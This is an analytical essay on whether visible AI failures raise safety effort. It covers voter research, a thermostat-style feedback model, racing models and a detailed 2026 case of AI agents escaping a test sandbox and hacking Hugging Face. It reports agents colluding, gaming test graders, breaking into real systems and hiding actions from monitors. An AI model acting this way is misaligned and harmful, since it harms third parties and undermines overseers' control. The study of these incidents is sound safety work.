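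Failures can improve the quality of safety work as well as its quantity, if engineers can diagnose them. NASA traced the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 to probable causes such as worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, and redesigned the spacecraft. Investigations of air crashes help keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. Some people think this is the main use of accidents, since only real ones show engineers exactly what goes wrong. NASA's engineers understood every component of their rocket, but AI developers often can't trace a model's behaviour to a cause, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. A failure that nobody can diagnose may therefore increase funding for safety work without improving its quality.

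### What voters reward

Natural disasters offer better measurements because they strike many places and governments record what they spend. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, across the 3,141 counties of the United States, with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. Doubling relief payments raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point. On average, voters did not respond to spending on preparedness. Yet each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all.

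Healy and Malhotra offer several possible explanations. Relief usually goes directly to individuals, while preparedness mostly pays for things that everyone shares. Journalists cover dramatic rescues more than improved drainage. A flood barrier may not be needed until the president who funded it has left office, and even then nobody sees the damage it prevented. Each of these would also apply to preventing AI failures, so politicians would have less to show voters for averting an AI disaster than for responding to one.

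Living through a disaster does not seem to change this. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People who had experienced disasters, according to either their own accounts or records of disasters where they lived, did not consistently choose more preparedness, and neither did people who expected to experience one. More patient people did choose more preparedness.

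Information made more difference. In one experiment, Bechtel and Mannino asked people whether they would vote for a dam that would reduce the damage from a future flood by about $20 million, with the stated cost set at random to $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support depended on the cost and, in another test, on how effective people believed preparedness to be. The effects were similar across political parties and for people with and without experience of disasters. A disaster may convince someone that floods are dangerous but not that dams are worth the money.

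Outbreaks led many parents to vaccinate, but a vaccination is quick, while a dam may take years to bring benefits. A company that has just suffered a break-in can also improve its own security quickly, but long-term alignment research is more like the dam. Failures should therefore increase security work more reliably than alignment research.

Voters may not be the main obstacle. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research published in 2022 by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators tend to underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be true if voters value preparedness but rarely notice who has paid for it. Bechtel and Mannino report that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

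### Would evidence of scheming move every developer?

Developers can respond without waiting for voters or legislators. *Scheming* is when an AI system pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other goals. In a debate about how many companies should develop advanced AI, one participant argued that strong experimental evidence of scheming would be a "massive game changer". If ordinary training methods produced schemers by default, he expected every project to do far more to detect and prevent scheming, because the evidence would change the minds of engineers, executives and regulators. Researchers could also start testing which conditions cause scheming and which prevent it.

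His critic expected the evidence to be ambiguous. The critic thought that even if it persuaded the leading developers, it might gain only one to three years before others caught up, unless governments stepped in. He gave such evidence a 30% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe.

The critic later became more doubtful. Companies had released models that blatantly lied, and many customers, including him, had switched to them because they were more capable. On the other hand, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. His opponent agreed that both events were relevant. These events suggest that companies fix faults that annoy customers but will tolerate some dishonesty in a useful product. A scheming model would behave well in everyday use, so customers would have little to complain about.

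Laboratory evidence can show a danger without anyone getting hurt. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests designing demonstrations for particular audiences, such as politicians or military leaders, and getting them to agree beforehand that a certain result would require action. This partly solves the problem of interpretation, because people who have agreed to this will find it harder to dismiss the result as a harmless bug.

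### The awareness loop

A post from September 2026 describes what happens if failures do raise effort. Visible failures make people more aware of the risk, which leads companies to put more effort into safety, either by choice or because governments require it. That effort reduces failures, so people worry less, effort falls, and failures become more common again. The author compares this to a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it gets warm.

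The loop settles where effort seems adequate for the failures that people can see, and the real danger may be far greater. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of failures a year is d/S, where d is the underlying danger and S is total safety effort. People see a fraction v of those failures and tolerate up to T visible ones a year. They increase effort when they see more than T and reduce it when they see fewer. Effort stops changing when

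v × d/S = T

so it settles at

S = v × d/T

Let d be 1,000 and T be 5.

| | Effort where the loop settles | All failures a year | Visible failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of failures are visible | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| A contributor adds 20 units | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| A quarter of failures are visible | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Three quarters are visible | 150 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Danger doubles, half are visible | 200 | 10 | 5 |

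The public sees five failures a year in every row, although total failures range from fewer than seven to twenty. The contributor's 20 units make no lasting difference, because others see fewer failures and cut back by the same amount. The crowding coefficient is −1, as it was for the developer with a fixed target. Here, though, people cut back because the world looks safer, even if they have never heard of the contributor. Others' cutbacks can therefore offset even safety work that no company would have done for itself, if that work reduces visible failures.

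The table also shows that halving v, the share of failures that people can see, halves effort and doubles the number of failures. Some critics of safety teams at AI companies similarly argue that these teams improve a company's apparent safety more than its actual safety, which weakens support for restricting it. In this model, disclosure has the opposite effect. If people see three quarters of failures instead of half, effort rises by 50% without anyone having to cause or permit an extra failure.

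The result depends on how people respond. Suppose others supply 20 units of effort for each failure they see in a year, instead of aiming for a tolerated number of failures. With half of failures visible, effort again settles at 100. But a contributor who adds 20 units now raises the total to about 110, because others cut back by only about 10. The crowding coefficient is then about −0.5, and the work is worth half as much as it would be without the loop, instead of being worth nothing.

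Displacement would be weaker still if effort rose easily and fell slowly. The rules and institutions created after Three Mile Island outlasted the news coverage, and a company that hires a hundred safety researchers after a failure may be slow to dismiss them after a year without one. In that case, preventing a failure might keep others from increasing their effort but would not cause them to reduce it. Nobody has measured whether AI developers and governments follow this pattern.

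The post acknowledges that the real loop is slow and jerky. A large failure can come without smaller ones first, and governments can overreact or underreact. The level at which effort settles also rises as AI systems become more capable, so effort may lag behind it for years. Work done in the meantime can prevent harm even if others would eventually have done as much.

### When preventing a failure displaces more effort than it adds

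The post also draws a more disputed conclusion, that if a large enough warning shot could lead to something like an international treaty on AI, then work that makes such a warning shot less likely might do slightly more harm than good. The work would add a little safety now but reduce the chance of a much larger effort later.

This could be true only under demanding conditions. The failure has to be survivable. People have to see it and recognise AI's part in it. Their response has to be well aimed, and it has to be one that would not have come about otherwise. One way to combine these conditions is to count everything in percentage points of the risk of catastrophe. The reduction in risk from preventing one failure is then

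s + bh − ag(1 − t)

Here s is the probability that the failure itself becomes a catastrophe. A well-aimed response, which has probability a, would lower the risk by g points. A badly aimed response, which has probability b, would raise it by h points. The probability that something else would bring about the well-aimed response anyway is t.

Suppose a is 20%, g is 10 points, b is 10%, h is 4 points and t is 50%. Preventing the failure then loses an expected 1-point benefit from the good response and avoids an expected 0.4-point harm from the bad one, so prevention reduces the overall risk if the failure's chance of becoming a catastrophe (s) is above 0.6%. If nothing else could bring about the good response (t = 0), that threshold rises to 1.6%. If the good response is 90% likely to happen anyway, prevention reduces the risk however small s is.

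The sum also leaves out the direct harm from the failure. A failure large enough to produce a treaty might kill people or destroy things they depend on, and that harm is certain if the failure happens, whereas the treaty is speculative. Some AI safety researchers are suspicious of any argument that a good safety measure should be forgone because small catastrophes might be useful. One of them distinguished between taking a measure already known to save lives, which people should do, and choosing which field to spend years developing, which always involves guesses about distant effects. Researchers can also look for hidden misalignment in experiments, so they don't need a disaster to learn that a method is unreliable.

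The argument is weaker still if sceptics are right that warning shots rarely work. If a failure leads to more effort only 3% of the time, a is 3%, and preventing the failure gives up an expected 0.15 points with the other numbers unchanged. That is less than the 0.4 points gained by avoiding a badly aimed response, so prevention is better even for a failure that could never become a catastrophe. It is therefore inconsistent to believe both that warning shots rarely work and that preventing them wastes a valuable opportunity.

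Whether a failure will be survivable is even harder to judge. The September post concedes that the loop stops working once AI systems are able to take over, because the next failure may then be a takeover instead of a warning. Before that, there may be a period in which only good safeguards prevent a takeover. Nobody can say exactly when such a period begins, and a failure that people expect to be small may be larger. In the example with t at 50%, an error of one percentage point in s can reverse the conclusion, and few people could claim to know the danger of a future AI system that precisely.

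The author also concedes that preventing failures is probably only a little harmful, even on the post's own assumptions. If people do less prevention, an early, minor failure may come first and prompt companies to do the missing work, which then prevents the larger failure that might have led to a treaty. The large warning shot is lost either way, but with less prevention the world also suffers the small failure. Most of ag in the formula may therefore never have been available, so prevention has less to displace.

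The argument is more convincing for work that hides failures than for work that prevents them. A superficial fix might remove the visible signs of a fault but leave the fault in place. In the thermostat model this lowers v without lowering d, so others reduce their effort while the danger stays the same. Work that removes the fault may also lead others to cut back, but the failures it prevents do not happen while they adjust.

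## Safety effort before and after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack was serious, public and survivable, so it is a rare chance to check whether visible failures raise safety effort. Effort rose afterwards, but some of the changes that people credit to the attack had begun months earlier, others had a second cause, and much of the increase that developers described went into security.

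### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got onto the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its own role on 21 July.

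METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test.

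METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators provide independent evidence of what the agents did, but their scope did not include OpenAI's planned remedies, so most of the evidence about what OpenAI did next comes from OpenAI.

### Earlier failures that stayed private

OpenAI had already received several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and decided not to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents had reached the internet again by 8 July.

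OpenAI made local repairs and carried on when its agents misbehaved in private, but it halted much of its research when similar misbehavior harmed another company and the public found out. This difference is consistent with visibility raising safety effort.

The comparison is imperfect because the attack on Hugging Face was also far more serious than the server failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board. They may have responded weakly because they misunderstood the problem, and might have done more if they had understood it, even with nobody outside watching.

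### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, but its *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, says that some smaller experimental runs were still waiting.

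The clearest published figure for the extra effort is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The total increase also depends on how much activity OpenAI had previously left unmonitored, which it did not disclose.

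OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not say how many. In May 2026, before the attack, Zico Kolter estimated that about 200 people worked on safety at the company (The Verge Today, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). Kolter chairs the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, and was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March, so safety staff were a little over 4% of the total. The company planned to have about 8,000 employees by the end of the year.

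Those plans make any later increase in safety staff hard to interpret. OpenAI would need about 355 safety staff to keep the same share of 8,000 employees. If it ended the year with 400, for example, it would have added 200, and ordinary growth would account for about 155 of them. The attack and all other causes would account for the remaining 45. That remainder would be larger if safety teams would otherwise have grown more slowly than the company, which is possible because most of the planned hires were in product development, engineering, research and sales.

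OpenAI may also have weakened one part of its safety work in a way that a count of safety staff would not show. The Financial Times reported that, soon after the attack, the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes, and given senior staff in other teams responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company denied this and said it had made only one leadership change, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that splitting up the team could bring the analysts closer to the engineers who build the systems, but would leave no single team responsible for raising the alarm.

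In its alignment work, OpenAI expanded training that rewards agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible. It is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and keep to their original task. OpenAI acknowledged in the technical report that many of its methods were in development well before the attack, so the attack probably brought forward or widened work that would have happened later.

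OpenAI also designed a new test based on the attack. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether they tried to compromise the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may behave better, but a model that recognised that it was being tested would get the same perfect score. The test also covers the kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI had just seen, so the response may do less about dangers that have not yet produced an incident.

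### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic gave the most precise staffing figure, saying it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and stopped developing most new product features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the engineers' move as part of the company's response to the summer's incidents.

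But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the transfer was part of a security campaign that began in early April. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers. Teams had to meet their targets before returning to their old jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer. The biggest documented movement of staff in 2026 therefore came before the attack, and Anthropic made it because of its own forecast of danger.

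Anthropic also started other safety work before the attack. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos training after the model began *reward hacking*, or getting rewards without doing the intended task. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. People outside the company couldn't have demanded this work, because they didn't yet know about the problems.

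The attack changed what Anthropic looked for. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own tests, and it confirms that the disclosure prompted the review. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems, and reported them on 30 July. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar noted that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

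Anthropic's change to how it monitors tests is the strongest evidence that one company's visible failure raised safety effort elsewhere. Anthropic had been checking only a sample of transcripts from most tests, after the tests had run. It now has an automated system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action takes effect, and alerts a person. The timing fits, Anthropic confirms the cause, and the spring security campaign had largely missed the area where the problem lay.

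After the attack, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, then tested it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment suggests how such an attack could arise, so the attack may have improved the quality of safety research as well as its quantity. Anthropic credits part of this to OpenAI's willingness to publish details. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, or of its own incidents.

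In a later assessment of those incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution, and has continued to expand its alignment training. These changes go beyond security, but the company gives no figure for their cost.

### Safety work that stopped

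The attack happened during a test of what a model can do, which is a form of safety work. At first, the attack reduced this kind of work. Anthropic paused outside organisations' cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. OpenAI stopped running advanced models, which also affected safety research. The company said it was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, which implies that some of that work had been on hold.

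Both of Anthropic's testing programmes were running again by 31 August, but under stricter conditions. Outside testers must now check their sandboxes before each test, confirm that the task has a solution, state what is off limits in every prompt and watch the model continuously. These requirements make each test more expensive, so if testing budgets stay the same, there will be fewer tests, although each should be safer and perhaps more informative.

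Serious failures could also make companies less willing to allow outside investigations. METR's investigators were aware that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again. They say this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. If developers do become more reluctant, the public will learn of a smaller share of failures, and the awareness loop will settle at a lower level of safety effort.

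Publicity about one problem can also draw attention away from others. On 14 August, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from very low to low, and most news coverage focused on that. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the same report contained a more serious disclosure, about filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Alarm about rogue agents would do little to correct a lapse like that.

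### Governments and voters

Governments act more slowly, so more of the measures that appeared after July had earlier causes. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, a state law on AI safety, on 6 July, five days before the break-in at Hugging Face and fifteen days before OpenAI disclosed its role. New York had settled the terms of its law, the RAISE Act, by the spring. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into several AI developers on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI's disclosure. Attributing every government measure in force or under way by the end of the year to the attack would therefore overstate the attack's effect.

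The attack more plausibly influenced what the White House did in the autumn. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. In October, a new federal body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting. It commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Incident reporting would respond directly to the kind of failure seen in July. It would also let governments see a larger share of failures, which could affect later safety effort more than the commissioned report.

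Spending by government AI safety institutes is a poor early measure of the response to the attack. Governments usually set these budgets a year or more ahead, so even a strong reaction in July would barely change spending in 2026. It would also be hard to tell whether a later increase was due to OpenAI's incident, an incident at the institute itself, or the growing abilities of the models it examines. The UK's AI Security Institute had such an incident, reporting on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.

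Voters moved towards regulation, but it isn't clear that the attack caused this. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter article *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More people named corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran or immigration enforcement. The clearest results came from local and state votes on data centres, where voters backed restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 votes. Those campaigns were mainly about noise, electricity bills and the environment. A ban on data centres in one state may simply send them to another, and it adds nothing to alignment research.

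Even if Congress is worried about AI, President Trump could veto its bills. In December, Wiblin noted in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats had won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He thinks narrower measures, such as protecting models from theft, could already attract enough support from both parties. So far, public concern has led more readily to voluntary promises and plans for reports than to binding federal rules.

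### Donors and campaign money

Annual grant totals from funders such as Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and the UK's Alignment Project would be a weak test of the attack's effect. The attack happened in July, so totals for 2026 combine grants made before and after it. A grant announced in October may also have been under discussion since March. Attributing a grant to the attack requires knowing when the funder decided to make it and what the funder would otherwise have done with the money.

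Political donations are easier to date because campaign groups have to report them every quarter. Leading the Future, a group that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It reported no new donations between July and September 2026. According to Hashim and Irwin, groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of election funding by then, and the headline of Curi (2026), *AI safety money floods into political races*, suggests the same. Tomorrow Together, which backs regulation of AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money.

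The attack could explain the timing, but so could the congressional elections in November, since donors give to campaigns before elections anyway. A group that had already raised more than $100 million might also have needed new money less. Campaign money pays for advertisements rather than research, so it can raise safety effort only if it leads to laws that require more of it.

### Separating the attack from other causes

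OpenAI's explanations do not fully agree. In August, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), although it said the attack had shown how urgent they were. In September, it wrote that after the attack it had paused certain training to secure its systems. Both statements can be true if the company was already planning better safeguards and the attack made it pause some training to install them.

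The other cause was Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI said on 7 August might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's preparedness framework, a set of rules first published in 2023, required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Astra played no part when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have slowed work on the model in August even without the attack.

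The order of events helps separate the effects of the attack from those of the concern about Astra. OpenAI stopped running advanced models in its research clusters immediately after the attack, before it announced that concern, so the halt was mostly due to the attack. The concern about Astra mostly explains its slower release. Both led to the two-week training pause and the new monitoring, but nothing published so far shows how much each contributed.

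| Response | When | Type | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers | April to early summer | Security, reliability and privacy | Growing capabilities |
| Illinois enacts SB 315 | 6 July | Law | Earlier concerns |
| OpenAI stops many uses of advanced models | July | Pause | The attack |
| Anthropic reviews its test transcripts | From 23 July | Monitoring | OpenAI's disclosure |
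| OpenAI slows Astra's development | August | Pause | Astra's abilities |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | By mid-August | Pause | The attack and Astra |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests | By August | Pause in safety work | Its own incidents |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary promise | Unclear |

Planned share sales could also have raised or lowered safety effort. A company about to sell shares to the public has reason to reassure investors about safety, but also to cut costs. OpenAI described its summer reorganisation as streamlining ahead of its share offering, and Anthropic sold shares in November. Either company might have announced more safeguards or fewer safety staff even if the attack had not happened.

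Rules made in advance also influence companies' safety effort, but companies can change them. OpenAI's framework helped slow Astra. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards, but in February 2026, five months before the attack, it dropped that pledge and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its pauses in August covered particular tests and training environments, not development as a whole.

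Researchers can't estimate a crowding coefficient from this single episode because it has no control group. Every comparable developer heard about the attack, and Anthropic, the obvious candidate for a control, changed its behaviour within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. Even with a control group, the result would measure the response to a failure rather than to a contributor's work. To estimate the coefficient, researchers would need to observe what companies and other funders did when outside support for safety work rose or fell for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a donor losing a fortune.

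The attack very probably caused OpenAI to halt some research and Anthropic to examine its tests. It probably also sped up monitoring and some alignment work at both companies. This is evidence that an attack like this can increase safety effort, but much weaker evidence about how long the added effort lasts.

### What remained by December

OpenAI's pauses were short. It released Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing its role in the attack. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run yet. Later that month, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day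 pause over security concerns*.

The September incident could mean that the summer's repairs had failed, or that OpenAI was now better at noticing escapes. Either way, the first response had not solved the problem, and a second failure could still stop training.

The changes to equipment and procedures have lasted longer. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes training its models offline and using other models to search for ways out. Those searches found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits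 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Outside scrutiny also increased somewhat. In early December, Zvi's weekly newsletter *AI #197* discussed OpenAI's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company in at least some form. It also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published proposals for AI legislation and described steps the company had already taken on its own. Meanwhile, both companies kept releasing models. By 19 November, these included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to *AI #195*.

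This pattern resembles the version of the awareness loop in which effort rises easily and falls slowly. Companies ended their pauses within weeks but kept the monitors and stronger sandboxes, which would take money and work to remove. However, less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and reminders of the danger had kept coming. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Nobody has yet seen what these companies would do after a long period without visible failures, when effort should fall if the loop is correct.

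## How rival developers change speed when danger or safety changes

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards and soon went back to releasing more capable models. The crowding coefficient counts the safeguards but not the releases. Adding development speed to the earlier formula gives

marginal value = P′(E) × (1 + c) − Q × v

where v is how much faster developers build because of one more unit of safety effort, and Q is how much each unit of speed lowers the chance of a good outcome. If v is positive, developers spend part of the added safety on speed. If v is negative, the extra work also slows them down, which makes it worth more than its direct effect.

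Economists call the positive case *risk compensation*. In the best-known example, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving less carefully. More occupants survived crashes, but more pedestrians died, and he concluded that the rules had not reduced total road deaths. Later studies mostly found that less careful driving offset less of the benefit than he had estimated.

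A developer could in principle offset all the safety gained from outside work by deploying sooner. Suppose a system carries a 10% risk of disaster, research cuts that risk by one percentage point a year, and the developer will deploy once the risk reaches 5%, which takes five years. If outsiders remove two further points, the developer deploys after three years, still at 5%, so their work brings deployment forward without making it safer. This is close to the claim that solving legible problems brings deployment forward. When developers compete and weigh safety against performance, they usually offset only part of the gain.

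### Cheaper safety and cheaper computing

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who split their computing power between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning a prize is its share of total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A × (safety computing)^a / performance^θ

and its performance is

B × (performance computing)^b

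Odds of 9 mean nine to one, or a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. A measures how effective safety research is, and B measures how effective performance research is. The exponents a and b set how quickly results improve with more computing. The last parameter, θ, measures the safety-performance trade-off. The higher θ is, the harder each gain in performance makes it to keep the system safe.

Outside safety research that developers can use raises A. If A doubles and safety spending stays the same, a developer can raise performance by a factor of 2^(1/θ) before the safety gain disappears. This means performance would have to double if θ is 1, but rise by only 41% if θ is 2. Any larger increase leaves the system less safe than it was before the research.

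Jensen and colleagues vary the price of computing rather than the effectiveness of safety research, but their equations also show how much competing developers would change their spending if safety research became more effective. Take two identical developers, with a and b both 0.5 and θ at 1, and suppose they lose only the prize in a disaster. Each starts with nine-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster, and a disaster caused by either one ruins both. If the effectiveness of safety research, A, doubles and neither developer reacts, the odds rise to 18 to one. In equilibrium, however, they cut safety spending by 29% and raise performance spending by 17%, so the odds rise only to about 14 to one. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster falls from 19% to 13%, whereas it would have fallen to 10% if neither had reacted.

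Rival developers react to outside safety work for two reasons. Each additional unit of safety spending helps less when a system is already safer, and the prize is worth competing harder for when a disaster is less likely to destroy it. Even so, the outside work keeps about 70% of its effect in this example.

Cheaper computing is riskier than cheaper safety, because developers can also use it for performance. If a developer doubles the computing it uses for both safety and performance, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(a − θb). With a and b at 0.5, the odds rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 29% if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, cheaper computing makes a safe outcome more likely only if a is greater than θb. They checked this by solving the model for many sets of values but did not prove it. A donor who gives a company computing time for safety should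 therefore ask what the company will do with the computing time it would otherwise have spent on safety.

Helping the more careful of two developers can also backfire. In the model, the rival may respond to a modest subsidy by cutting corners to keep up, and the careful developer's extra safety may not offset this. A very large subsidy works better because the rival can no longer compete, so the subsidised developer is free to concentrate on safety. That result assumes the value of the prize is fixed. A developer that wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake would still have a reason to hurry.

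### When two firms race and when they pace

In that model, developers choose once and never see what the others do next. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A *safety threshold* marks the most capable AI that existing safety research and institutions can handle. It advances at a constant speed g, which is slower than full speed.

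There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the yearly rate of disaster, so a λ of 0.05 means a risk of roughly 5% a year. If firms pause above the threshold, the risk remains until safety catches up, because the dangerous system already exists.

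A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed g, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β). Pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) compared with racing, but racing exposes both firms to the hazard.

Suppose the hazard is the same however far the leader is above the threshold, and let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. Per unit of current profit, joint pacing from the threshold is worth

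1 / (r − g(α − β))

and joint racing is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

When α − β is 0.1, the cutoff hazard is 0.05 if safety advances at half of full speed and 0.02 if it advances at 0.8 of full speed. Faster safety progress lowers the cutoff because firms that pace themselves to it give up less growth.

This inequality compares the firms' payoffs when both pace and when both race. It does not fully determine what they will do, since neither firm can choose for the other. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing becomes an equilibrium at this cutoff, but that racing remains one until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

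The second cutoff is higher because a firm gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens, only the leader can reduce the risk by itself, since the risk depends on the more advanced system. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, it loses growth of (1 − g)α. If the rival slowed too, the leader would recover (1 − g)β of that through weaker competition. So over a range of hazards, both firms would be better off slowing together but can remain stuck in a race.

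With α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, which are again invented numbers, the outcomes are:

| | Slower safety progress (g = 0.5) | Faster safety progress (g = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of 0.03 | Racing only | Racing or pacing |
| Hazard of 0.10 | Racing or pacing | Pacing only |

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, an agreement to pace along the threshold cannot last, because either firm could break away and do at least as well as in a joint race, whatever its rival did. The same pattern holds when the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, with an *effective hazard* in place of λ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

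Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms don't reach it from every starting point. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait. If capabilities are already too far above the threshold, the firms would lose too much by waiting and find it too risky. With a hazard of 0.10, g of 0.5 and a discount rate of 15%, two tied firms pause if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years and race if it would take longer.

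### Danger and slow safety progress pull apart

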